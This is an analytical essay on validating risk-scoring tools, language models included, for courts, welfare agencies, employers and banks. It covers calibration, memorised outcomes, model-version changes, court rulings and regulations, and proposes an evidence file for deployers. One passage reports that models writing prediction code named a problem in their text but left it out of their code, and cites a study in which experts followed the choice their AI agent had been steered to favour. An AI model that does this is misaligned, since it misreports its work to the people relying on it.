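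Newer models have replaced all three, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate a current model would be. They are more useful for deciding what to test, because a developer who checked only one prompt would have missed the effects of the photograph and the instruction.

A more recent study of newer systems, *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (Farber, 2025), used invented cases to compare ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with human experts. The experts used the HCR-20, a guide to judging the risk of violence. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did, and gave higher scores. They put more weight on past offences, while the experts put more weight on recent improvement. Because the cases were invented, there were no outcomes to show which group was more accurate, and the models could have agreed on scores that were too high.

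### Whether the stated probabilities are right

When a model outputs a risk of 30%, nothing in its training guarantees that 30 of every 100 people given that prediction will have the outcome. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bands and average the gap between predicted and observed frequency across the bands.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) estimated Florida voters' race from their names. GPT-4o's probabilities had an error of 16 percentage points, compared with 10 for the standard statistical method and 3 for a simple model fitted to labels from a language model. Language models ranked people at least as well as the standard method but, like EuroSCORE, gave inaccurate probabilities. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) also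 found poor calibration in GPT-4o mini and Llama across many datasets. The models' confidence helped identify their less reliable predictions, but mainly on tasks they already did well. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Later models are more accurate but still need correction. In the cancer trial study, 75% of trials were completed, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini did much better than a forecaster who gave every trial the base rate. DeepSeek forecast exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of trials and did worse than that forecaster until the researchers recalibrated its answers.

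*VRLLM* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 10,000 financial transactions without training them for the task. None caught any target cases at the required false-alarm rate. GPT-6 Astra gave only 266 distinct scores, and some other models gave 40 to 49. With 40 distinct scores, an average of 250 transactions share each one, so a deployer can't set a threshold precisely.

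*Scalable Delphi* (2026), by contrast, reported a calibration error of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points when models estimated how often AI agents would succeed at security tasks. The researchers had given the models the success rates of similar agents. A court could likewise give a model local reoffending rates by age and record, but the court could also read those rates from a table.

According to *CURA* (2026), most studies of language models that predict risk from medical records report how well the models rank patients by risk but neglect calibration, the same omission that Fazel and colleagues found in criminal justice. Other kinds of pretrained model still need local data. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested neural networks that are trained on simulated tables and then make predictions from a hospital's own records. They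 were no better calibrated than an ordinary regression formula on the same amount of data, and helped mainly with the smallest samples. The study recommends recalibrating with data from 500 or more of the hospital's own patients if the developers had few cases or the hospital serves a different population.

### Models that choose the wrong outcome

An agency may instead ask a language model to write the code for an ordinary prediction tool. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave this task to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and collected 9,240 responses. In one setting, a child welfare hotline wants to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody investigates. Past investigations have changed many of the recorded outcomes, the problem Coston and colleagues described. One solution is to train only on families who were not investigated. This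 works if investigators based their decisions on recorded facts and sometimes left alone families similar to those they investigated.

The table shows how often the code predicted the right outcome. In the "basic" condition, the prompt gave only the task and the data. In the "explained" condition, the prompt also described in plain language how past decisions affected outcomes and how the agency would use the predictions.

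| Setting | Older models, basic | Newer models, basic | Older models, explained | Newer models, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

The newer models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, needed only the plain description. Without it, 57% of their child welfare responses mentioned the problem in the text but ignored it in the code. Most of these included a warning that the code did not estimate the risk without an investigation, so a careful reader could have caught the error. But Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour, which suggests that many readers would miss it. A deployer should therefore write down the outcome it wants to predict before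 it asks a model for code, and check that the code uses it. Zhang and Coston did not run the code or test other faults, such as biased arrest records.

### When the model may have seen the outcomes

Developers usually test a tool on past cases because the outcomes are already known. A language model's training text may include those outcomes. A local news report might describe a defendant's second arrest, or a researcher might have put the dataset online. The test then measures memory as well as prediction, and ordinary checks on the case file won't find this leakage.

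The Florida records have been public since 2016, so any recent model may have trained on them. The models that Mallari and colleagues tested did no better than COMPAS, which suggests that any memorized records helped them little. If a newer model did much better on the same records, nobody could tell how much of the gain came from memorization. Zhang and Coston suspect that memorization also affected their own results, because the models did best on the job-training data, which economists have studied for decades.

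Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a language model's test result. Suppose that a model with no such memory would give a 40% risk to a woman who did go on to reoffend. Its Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, would be 0.6 squared, or 0.36. If something in the training text moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this result in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and show that the gain is largest where the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well. In criminal justice, an example is a supposedly low-risk person who commits a notorious crime, which is the kind of case a validation study needs to score without leakage.

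The usual check for memorisation compares a model's results on events before and after its training cut-off, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers came after the cut-off, so the models could not have memorised them. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern that is supposed to indicate memorisation. This is probably because a model has more up-to-date information about the months just after its cut-off than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone, however many, cannot distinguish this legitimate advantage from memorisation.

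One such source is the cut-off date itself. Without memorisation, accuracy should change gradually over time, so a sudden drop at the cut-off indicates memorised outcomes. Another is a similar model with an earlier cut-off, which shows how much accuracy changes with time alone. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found clear evidence of leakage at the cut-off in one case and no significant leakage in five models that the usual check had flagged. Contamination is therefore not inevitable, but a deployer has to test for it.

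*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that masking identities or instructing a model to ignore later information does not necessarily prevent lookahead bias, and advises using only data from after the training cut-off. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that the real cut-off can fall months before the date the supplier reports. That error is harmless to a deployer that tests only on outcomes after the reported date, but it would mislead one that looked for a sudden drop in accuracy at that date. The model must also have no web access and no training after the cut-off.

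How long it takes to collect uncontaminated test cases depends on the outcome. Suppose a model's training data end in January and the supplier releases it in July. A hospital that predicts sepsis already has six months of such cases, but a parole board that predicts reoffending over two years has none and must wait at least another 18 months. Silent running also avoids contamination, since nobody can train a model on outcomes that have not happened, but it takes just as long.

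By then the model may no longer be on sale. Zhang and Coston tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and by mid-November both had successors. A deployer that needs long-term outcomes therefore has to get a fixed version that will remain available for the test and the period of use, either by contract or by running a model whose files it holds. If it can't, it should not use the model for decisions that depend on long-term predictions.

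### Which changes void the evidence

Some changes need only a new calculation, while others require a new validation study. The following rules are a proposal based on how each change can affect the scores:

| Change | What remains valid | What the deployer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | All scores, the AUC and calibration | Recalculate error rates and net benefit from stored scores |
| Population | Results for the original population | Validate on the new population |
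| Prompt or settings | The stored test cases | Score them all again and recalculate every measure |
| Source of the text | Little, unless both sources give the same ratings | Score a sample from both sources, and validate again if ratings differ |
| Model version | Stored cases whose outcomes postdate the new cut-off | Score those cases again, or collect new ones |

A new threshold is the simplest case, but evidence on decisions still has to be collected again, because more people may now get a high rating and staff may respond differently to frequent flags.

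As the Llama result shows, a new prompt requires rescoring every case, but it does not require a new follow-up. A developer who tries fifty prompts on the same cases and keeps the best risks overfitting to those cases, so the deployer should hold some cases back and use them only once, to test the final prompt.

The source of the text can change without anyone thinking of it as a change to the tool. Officers might start dictating notes instead of typing them, or use another language model to draft them, which would change the wording but not the facts.

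A new model version is the most serious change because it can invalidate the test cases as well as the results. Cases that arose after the old version's training cut-off may fall before the new version's. The risk is lower for records that have never been public, provided that the supplier has not trained on them.

A new version of a model can perform better on average and still be unsafe to swap in. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 on the same prediction task in eight fields. Accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points and calibration improved, but the newer model was still badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.63. Two versions can also have the same AUC and flag different people. If each flags 300 of 1,000 prisoners and only 240 are on both lists, the switch changes the rating of 120 people. The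 deployer should report that number and examine those cases.

These checks are impossible without knowing which version produced each score. In the study of chemistry answers, the researchers requested Jev's "latest" version and did not record which one answered in their main runs, so they could only infer it from a separate test on the same day. Deployers should request a dated version and record it with every score, along with the prompt, the settings and the text.

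### Change plans approved in advance

If every update needed a new approval, suppliers might leave known faults in place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Congress authorised such plans in 2022.

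The guidance in force is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. Its recommendations are not binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also explains when a change still needs a new submission. It asks for the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 edition, which sets them out in detail:

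- a short list of specific changes, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, with how often they will happen and whether software will make them automatically
- a protocol for each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with pass marks set in advance, and how users will learn of the update
- an assessment of the risks and benefits of the changes.

The 2024 edition requires the manufacturer to keep test data separate from training data. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and not make the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable when, say, a data file was corrupt, but it could let a manufacturer retest until the change passes, so a regulator should see every attempt. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application,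 and the FDA can seize a device if its manufacturer departs from the plan.

The manufacturer also has to compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version. If a plan allowed each update to lose up to 0.01 of AUC compared with the previous version, six updates could each pass and together reduce the AUC from 0.70 to 0.64, a loss that a comparison with the original would reveal.

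Only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, and 72% of those plans contained all four elements the researchers looked for (Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026). The number may be low partly because the FDA published its first final guidance for AI devices late in that period. The plans also have little or no record with language models. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

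Courts and welfare agencies could adopt the same idea. Unlike a device manufacturer, however, a court that rents a language model does not control its updates. Its plan would need a promise from the supplier not to replace the model without notice, and the court would have to stop using the scores if the supplier broke that promise. As with the FDA's plans, the intended use would have to stay the same, so a plan for a score used to set pretrial supervision could not cover sentencing.

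### What carries over from criminal justice

Most of the existing evidence applies regardless of what produces the scores. The arithmetic of base rates, the missing outcomes for people who were detained, the bias in arrest data and the need to test decisions as well as predictions are the same for a language model as for the PSA. Research on how often two probation officers agree about a case is a useful guide to testing whether a model gives the same case the same score on each run.

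Existing tools also provide a standard to beat. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Those figures come from different places, so a deployer should score its own cases with both the language model and a simple formula. If the language model does no better than a formula based on age and past convictions, the agency has no reason to accept the extra uncertainty. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) similarly compares a specially trained model with the base rate, the same model before that training, and GPT-5.

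The reassurance that comes from decades of testing doesn't carry over to language models. Researchers could pool many studies of the LSI-R because its questions stayed largely the same. No version of a language model is likely to last long enough for that, so regulators will have to judge a deployer's testing procedure as much as any single result. The predictive validity that older tools lost in new places also doesn't indicate how much a language model will lose.

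The best argument for language models is that they can use free text. The few bail judges who improved on an algorithm seem to have used information it lacked, and some of that information may be in the case notes. Zhang and Coston cite a study of housing placement in which training a model on summaries of case notes improved both accuracy and fairness. But notes also contain the opinions of the staff who wrote them. If an officer has written that a man is dangerous, a model that gives him a high score may only be repeating the officer's judgement, much as the sepsis model's score rose after a doctor prescribed antibiotics. To find out, a deployer can remove the opinions from a sample of files and see how much accuracy the model loses.

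## What existing rules already demand

Congress requires yearly validation of PATTERN, and the FDA reviews manufacturers' plans for changing AI medical devices. Most tools that courts, employers and welfare agencies use fall under looser rules, and regulators revised, postponed or withdrew several of those rules in 2026.

### A warning in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis's presentence report in Wisconsin included risk scores from a tool called COMPAS, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation, calling Loomis "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis appealed, partly because he could not test the tool's formula, which its maker kept secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal, reasoning that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the report and argue that the scores were wrong. But a defendant who confirms that the report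 lists his 12 arrests correctly still can't tell whether people with 12 arrests reoffend as often as the tool implies.

The court did require any presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings, including one that "no cross-validation study for a Wisconsin population has yet been completed". Under its ruling, judges may use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison or to set the terms of supervision, but not to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

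Wisconsin's corrections department therefore has to tell the judge in every report that it lacks a local validation, but doesn't have to carry one out. The court wrote that places using such tools must be able to monitor their accuracy, but set no deadline or penalty. It cited a 2007 study for California's prisons that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, and a 2010 study that found the tool reliable. It declined to judge the research and left sentencing judges to decide how much weight the scores deserve.

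The court also did not decide whether COMPAS would pass the *Daubert* test, which many American courts apply to expert evidence at trial, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. The limits on use are hard to enforce because an appeal court can rarely disprove a judge's statement that the scores didn't affect the sentence. In this case, the trial judge later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the scores, and the court accepted that they had carried little or no weight. In Virginia, researchers could detect the influence of a risk score only by comparing many offenders on either side of a cut-off.

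### A duty to do the research in Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous (Métis) prisoner in Canada, challenged the prison service's use of five assessment tools, including the PCL-R, the VRAG and Static-99, arguing that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps to ensure" that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that risk scores count as such information. It found that the service had broken the law because it had known about the concern for years and kept using the tools without researching whether they worked for Indigenous people.

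The service had to investigate whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous prisoners and, depending on the answer, might have to stop using them. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were biased, and the court did not find that they were. In Wisconsin, the lack of a local study led only to a warning.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), a summary for the public, describes the duty more strongly, as a duty to show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. The judgment itself set no minimum accuracy and no deadline. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and declared that the service had broken the law, but did not order it to stop using the tools.

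Prisoners cannot easily check what has happened since the ruling, because the correctional system is opaque, as Hill and Wolfe write in *Ewert v. Canada*. In 2022 Canada's Auditor General found that Indigenous and Black prisoners went to higher-security prisons at twice the average rate. The audit recommended that outside experts help review the Custody Rating Scale, the form that guides those placements. That scale was not among the five tools Ewert challenged, but the recommendation suggests that the ruling had not led the correctional service to re-examine all its tools.

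### Detailed standards for hiring, now on their way out

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978, contain the most detailed official standards for validity studies. They cover any procedure for choosing employees, from a written test to an algorithm. But an employer needs evidence of validity only if the procedure has an "adverse impact", which normally means that one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, an employer that hires 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.70 and needs evidence. An employer whose algorithm predicts nothing doesn't need any evidence if it hires both groups at the same rate.

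An employer that does need evidence can show that scores are related to job performance. Its study should:

- justify the measure of performance by analysing the job, and check it for bias
- use people who resemble, as far as feasible, the candidates normally available for the job
- guard against results that owe something to chance, for instance by cross-validation
- test whether the procedure is unfair to any group, where there are enough people to do so.

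Under the guidelines, a test's general reputation and its publisher's promotional material do not count as evidence of validity. An employer can rely on another employer's study if the jobs are similar, and can use a procedure while its own study is under way if it already has substantial evidence of validity.

The guidelines' weak point is that they set no minimum strength for the relationship between a score and job performance. They generally treat the two as related if the relationship is statistically significant at the 5% level, which is easier to reach with more data. If half of a firm's employees do well in a job, a score needs an AUC of about 0.61 to be significant with records on 100 employees, 0.54 with 1,000, and 0.51 with 10,000. A large employer could therefore validate a tool that is barely better than guessing, while a small one could fail to validate a much better tool.

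The federal government now wants to abandon the guidelines. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work. The government's personnel office, OPM (2026), then removed references to them from federal hiring rules. According to the law firm NT Lakis (2026), federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures. The firm expects only a limited effect on private employers.

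The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent its own rescission of the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC plans to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). On that schedule, its version of the guidelines is still formally in force in December 2026, though the government's own lawyers consider it unlawful.

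Employers can still be liable for discriminatory effects, because Title VII itself requires them to show that a practice with such an effect is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the Justice Department would require less evidence of this, treating selection procedures as "presumptively job-related" and objecting only to those with no plausible link to the job. A vendor could meet that test without any validation study. Former EEOC leaders reply that the department relies heavily on an opinion by a single Supreme Court justice. The department's view binds federal agencies but not courts, so judges may continue to expect validity studies.

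### Pretrial services, banks and federal agencies

A 2019 California law requires every pretrial agency that uses a risk tool to validate it at least once every three years. The agency must publish its validation studies and the tool's items and weights, so defendants can see the kind of information that COMPAS's maker kept secret from Loomis. The state's Judicial Council lists the agencies that have complied, including any that published poor results.

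In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk that advised banks to have models validated by people who had neither developed nor used them and had no stake in the result. It also advised banks to compare forecasts with actual outcomes and review each model at least once a year. The regulators rescinded this guidance on 17 April 2026, along with 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

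The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, describes the replacement, which bases scrutiny on the risk a model poses. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) addresses every bank that agency supervises but expects the guidance to matter most to those with over $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. A bank that scores borrowers with a regression formula therefore falls under the guidance, while one that uses a language model for the same decision does not, although language models need more testing. Examiners can question a bank's testing in either case, but guidance does not have the force of law.

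In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people. These practices include testing before deployment that reflects "expected real-world outcomes", a written impact assessment reviewed by someone not involved in developing the system, and monitoring during use. An agency that can't get a vendor's code or data must test the system by other means, such as submitting cases and studying the answers.

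An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver, which is a stronger consequence than any in the court rulings or state laws above. But the memorandum sets no accuracy standard, lets the agency's own staff carry out the review, and does not apply to courts or state agencies. An agency can also argue that the requirements don't cover its system because the score is only one factor among several and not a principal basis for the decision.

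### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many of these tools as high-risk, including AI systems that assess the risk of reoffending, screen job applicants, or decide who is eligible for public benefits. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it into service under its own name. Before a high-risk system is sold or used, its provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Test data must be "sufficiently representative" and take account of the place and setting where the system will be used.

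The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must declare that level, and how it measured accuracy, in the instructions for use. After the sale, the provider must collect performance data under a monitoring plan. For most of these uses, the provider certifies its own compliance. Among the uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can currently need certification by an outside body.

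A deployer must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it appears to pose a risk. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and notify the authorities. That assessment covers who is affected and how they could be harmed, but it need not test the system's accuracy on the deployer's own cases.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the changes marked.

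The rules are looser for older systems. A hiring tool that a private employer starts using in November 2027 never has to comply unless its design changes significantly. If a public authority uses the same tool, the deadline is 2 August 2030. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Each member state decides how much its public authorities can be fined, so a probation service might face no fine.

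A 2026 change allows deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary. This removes one obstacle to measuring calibration by group, but the change "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

The other change applies when an agency uses a general-purpose language model to predict reoffending. The agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original developer normally has to give it technical documentation and access for testing. The developer can avoid this obligation by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The agency would still have all the provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to carry them out.

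### Is a statistical formula an AI system?

All of this depends on whether a tool counts as AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions". The Dutch probation service regarded OxRec as an ordinary statistical formula outside the Act, but the Dutch justice inspectorate argued in an annex to its report on the service's algorithms, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, that OxRec is an AI system.

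The Act's definition of an AI system can be read to include or exclude OxRec. The preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", but OxRec's weights came from fitting a model to the records of Swedish prisoners. Its formula also produces a prediction that influences decisions. On the other hand, a probation officer with a calculator could work out the same score. OxRec also doesn't change once its weights are set, but this is a weak argument for excluding it, because the Act provides only that AI systems "may" adapt after deployment.

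The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition help the probation service more. They exclude some systems that use established methods such as linear or logistic regression, on the grounds that these do not go beyond "basic data processing". OxRec uses a closely related method. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* ("What falls under the AI Act"), also use OxRec as their example to explore the line between traditional statistics and AI.

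Whether OxRec counts as AI matters now, even though the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would not apply to it until 2030. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems, including those already in use, that predict whether somebody will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. A service whose officers reach their own conclusions from verifiable facts about a person's offending is probably within the law, but one that only passed on the score could be breaking it if OxRec is AI.

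The inspection led the service to pause OxRec before the legal question was settled. The inspectorate had found, among other faults, that the service had swapped two of the tool's formulas. Prosecutors, the judiciary and the prison service agreed to the pause, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch justice ministry. The service plans to resume using the tool once it has made improvements.

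The boundary is a poor guide to who needs protection. Suppose a probation service has two tools that give every offender the same score, one built by logistic regression and the other by a more complex form of machine learning. They would make the same mistakes about the same people, yet the Act might cover only the second. The US memorandum avoids part of this problem because its definition does not exclude technically simple systems. An even better rule would base the duty to show evidence on what a score is used to decide, whatever method produced it.

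### What the rules leave open

The table compares the rules on three questions that a validation study has to answer. It includes the 2011 bank guidance, which no longer applies, because that guidance was unusually clear about who should do the testing.

| Rule | Tested on whom | Result required | Tested by whom | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin | No test required | None | Nobody | Judges get a warning and can still use the score |
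| *Ewert*, Canada | Indigenous prisoners | None stated | The prison service has to arrange it | A court can declare the use unlawful |
| Uniform Guidelines, US | People like the usual candidates | Statistical significance | The employer or its consultants | The employer may lose a discrimination case |
| California pretrial law | People assessed before trial | None stated | The agency has to arrange it | The agency is not listed as compliant |
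| Bank guidance of 2011, US (rescinded) | The bank's own cases, by comparing forecasts with outcomes | Set by the bank | People with no stake in the model | Examiners could criticise the bank |
| M-25-21, US federal agencies | Cases that reflect real use | None stated | The agency, with an internal reviewer | The agency must stop, unless it grants a waiver |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | People and settings like those intended | Set by the provider | Usually the provider | Fines, though perhaps not for public bodies |

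None of these rules sets a maximum share of false alarms or requires a deployer to say how many it will accept for each correct flag. The EU AI Act comes closest, because it requires testing against thresholds set in advance. But it lets the provider choose those thresholds, even though the deployer is the one who knows whether a high score will lead to a phone call or to prison.

The EU Act and M-25-21 both refer to the conditions of use, but neither plainly requires a test on the deployer's own recent cases. A provider could test a tool on prisoners from several countries, call that sample representative, and sell the tool to a probation service with a very different base rate. The service would be told accurately how the tool performed on other people, but none of these rules expressly requires it to recalculate the predictive value at its own base rate.

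## An evidence file for deployers

The deployer should be responsible for filling that gap. Before it acts on any score, it should have to compile an evidence file of ten items, which bring together the requirements suggested so far. If an item is missing or out of date, the deployer should not be allowed to use the scores. How much evidence each item needs depends on what the tool can do to people.

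### The ten items

1. The intended use and the threshold, with reasons. The deployer names the decision, what happens to people on each side of the threshold, and how many false alarms it will accept for each true case. Without this, a tool can drift from one purpose to another, such as from offering treatment to keeping people in prison.
2. The outcome and its known errors. The deployer names the event it wants to prevent, the recorded event it uses instead, the follow-up period, and the people whose outcomes are missing. An agency that skips this step may count honest mistakes as fraud, as Britain's benefits department did.
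3. An independent local validation. People with no stake in the tool test it on the deployer's recent cases, with scores that its own staff or software produced. The LSI family of questionnaires did far worse in American use than in its development sample.
4. Calibration, overall and by group. PATTERN, the US federal prison tool, looked sound for men as a whole but understated the risk for Native American men.
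5. Predictive value at the local base rate. The deployer reports the flags, correct flags and misses for every 1,000 of its own cases. On its Tajik figures, only 5% of OxRec's flags would be right where the base rate is 3%.
6. A comparison with current practice and with a simple rule, such as a formula that uses only age and past convictions. Such formulas have done about as well as more complex ones in predicting reoffending. If the tool doesn't beat the simple rule by a margin that the deployer set in advance, the deployer should prefer the simple rule, which is easier to check and to challenge.
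7. Proof that the installed software computes the validated model. The Dutch probation service swapped two of OxRec's formulas, a fault that no study of the published formulas could have found. The deployer should have somebody recompute the scores of a random sample of cases separately. If 1% of the installed scores were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain at least one error 95% of the time. Invented cases should cover rare combinations and blank fields, which a random sample can miss.
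8. A plan for use by staff. It states who sees the score, what training they get, when they may depart from it and how they record their reasons. Virginia's judges used their risk score more leniently for young offenders, so the policy had different effects from those its formula implied.
9. Monitoring and stopping rules, with the numbers that would make the deployer suspend the tool. Officials kept using PATTERN's scores while one review after another found the same kind of racial miscalibration.
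10. An expiry date, no later than two years after the researchers stop counting outcomes. The Bureau of Justice Assistance advises agencies to reassess sooner if their practices and the people they deal with change often.

Stopping rules are better based on the outcomes of people below the threshold, who get no extra help, because help given to flagged people can make correct warnings look wrong. In the Tajik figures, about 10% of unflagged people reoffend. A deployer could suspend the tool if that rate rose above 13% in any batch of 1,000 scored cases, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

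Each file covers one use. If a probation service uses a score to offer treatment and later wants to show the score to a parole board, the service needs a new file with its own threshold and comparison with current practice.

### How many people the test needs

Even if a tool predicts exactly the right number of outcomes for a population, the observed-to-expected ratio in a sample will differ from 1 by chance. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

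√[(1 − base rate) ÷ (n × base rate)]

where n is the number of people in the test. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. An interval of about 0.90 to 1.10 therefore needs a standard error of 0.051, which gives these sample sizes:

| Base rate | People needed | People with the outcome among them |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12,430 | 373 |
| 15% | 2,180 | 327 |
| 30% | 900 | 269 |

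The number of outcomes matters more than the number of people. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six medical models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 outcomes, and ideally 200 or more. With 100 outcomes at a base rate of 15%, the 95% confidence interval around an observed-to-expected ratio of 1 would run from about 0.83 to 1.20. That is enough to expose a badly miscalibrated tool but not to rule out an error of 15%.

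A small validation study can make an accurate model look badly calibrated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 validation studies of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, and assumed that the model's predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the calibration curves still showed observed risks of anything from 0 to about 30%. Riley and colleagues regard rules such as "100 outcomes" as only a starting point, because the sample size needed also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. A package for the statistics programs Stata and R calculates the sample size for a particular model in one line of code.

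Another measure often needs a larger sample than the ratio does. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) reworks the covid-19 example, in which 43% of patients got worse. Measuring the ratio took 425 patients, the AUC 359 and the calibration slope 1,056. By a rough calculation, a criminal justice tool with an AUC of 0.70 and a base rate of 15% would need about 2,900 people to measure the slope to within 0.15 either way, and a little over 800 to measure the AUC to within 0.05. At a base rate of 3%, the slope would need about 11,000 people, slightly fewer than the ratio would need.

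A deployer can justify a wider interval when the outcome is rare. If a tool predicts an average risk of 3%, a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10 means a true average between 2.7% and 3.3%, which may be more precise than the decision needs. About 2,500 people are enough for an interval of 0.80 to 1.25. The deployer should choose the interval before it sees the results and explain why an error of that size would not change how it treats people.

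Each group that the deployer reports on needs its own sample of the same size. At a base rate of 15%, that is 2,180 people per group, or 10,900 for five groups of equal size. Groups are seldom equal, and the deployer would have to score 109,000 people to get 2,180 from a group that makes up 2% of cases. Until it has enough, it should publish the wide interval and try to combine its data with those of other agencies. In the meantime it has no good option for high-stakes decisions. If it ignores the scores of that group only, it treats people differently by race or ethnicity, which the law may forbid. If it uses the scores for everyone, it repeats what the Canadian prison service did to Indigenous prisoners. It is safer to limit the score's effect on decisions about everyone.

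### Matching the evidence to the stakes

| What a score can lead to | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|
| An offer of help that people can refuse without penalty | A published validation from elsewhere, a projected predictive value at the local base rate, and the items on use, outcome, software, staff, stopping and expiry. Local results with at least 100 outcomes follow by a fixed date |
| Closer supervision, an inspection, or another restriction that staff can soon reverse | All ten items before use, with at least 100 outcomes |
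| Detention, a longer sentence, loss of a benefit or refusal of a job | All ten items, a ratio interval of about 0.90 to 1.10, and a randomised or staggered trial in which decisions improved |

The worst thing a score can lead to for any person should determine the row. An offer of drug treatment belongs in the last row if refusing it counts against a prisoner at a parole hearing. Similarly, if a housing office has 50 flats for 1,000 applicants and gives them to those with the highest scores, the worst outcome is being refused a flat.

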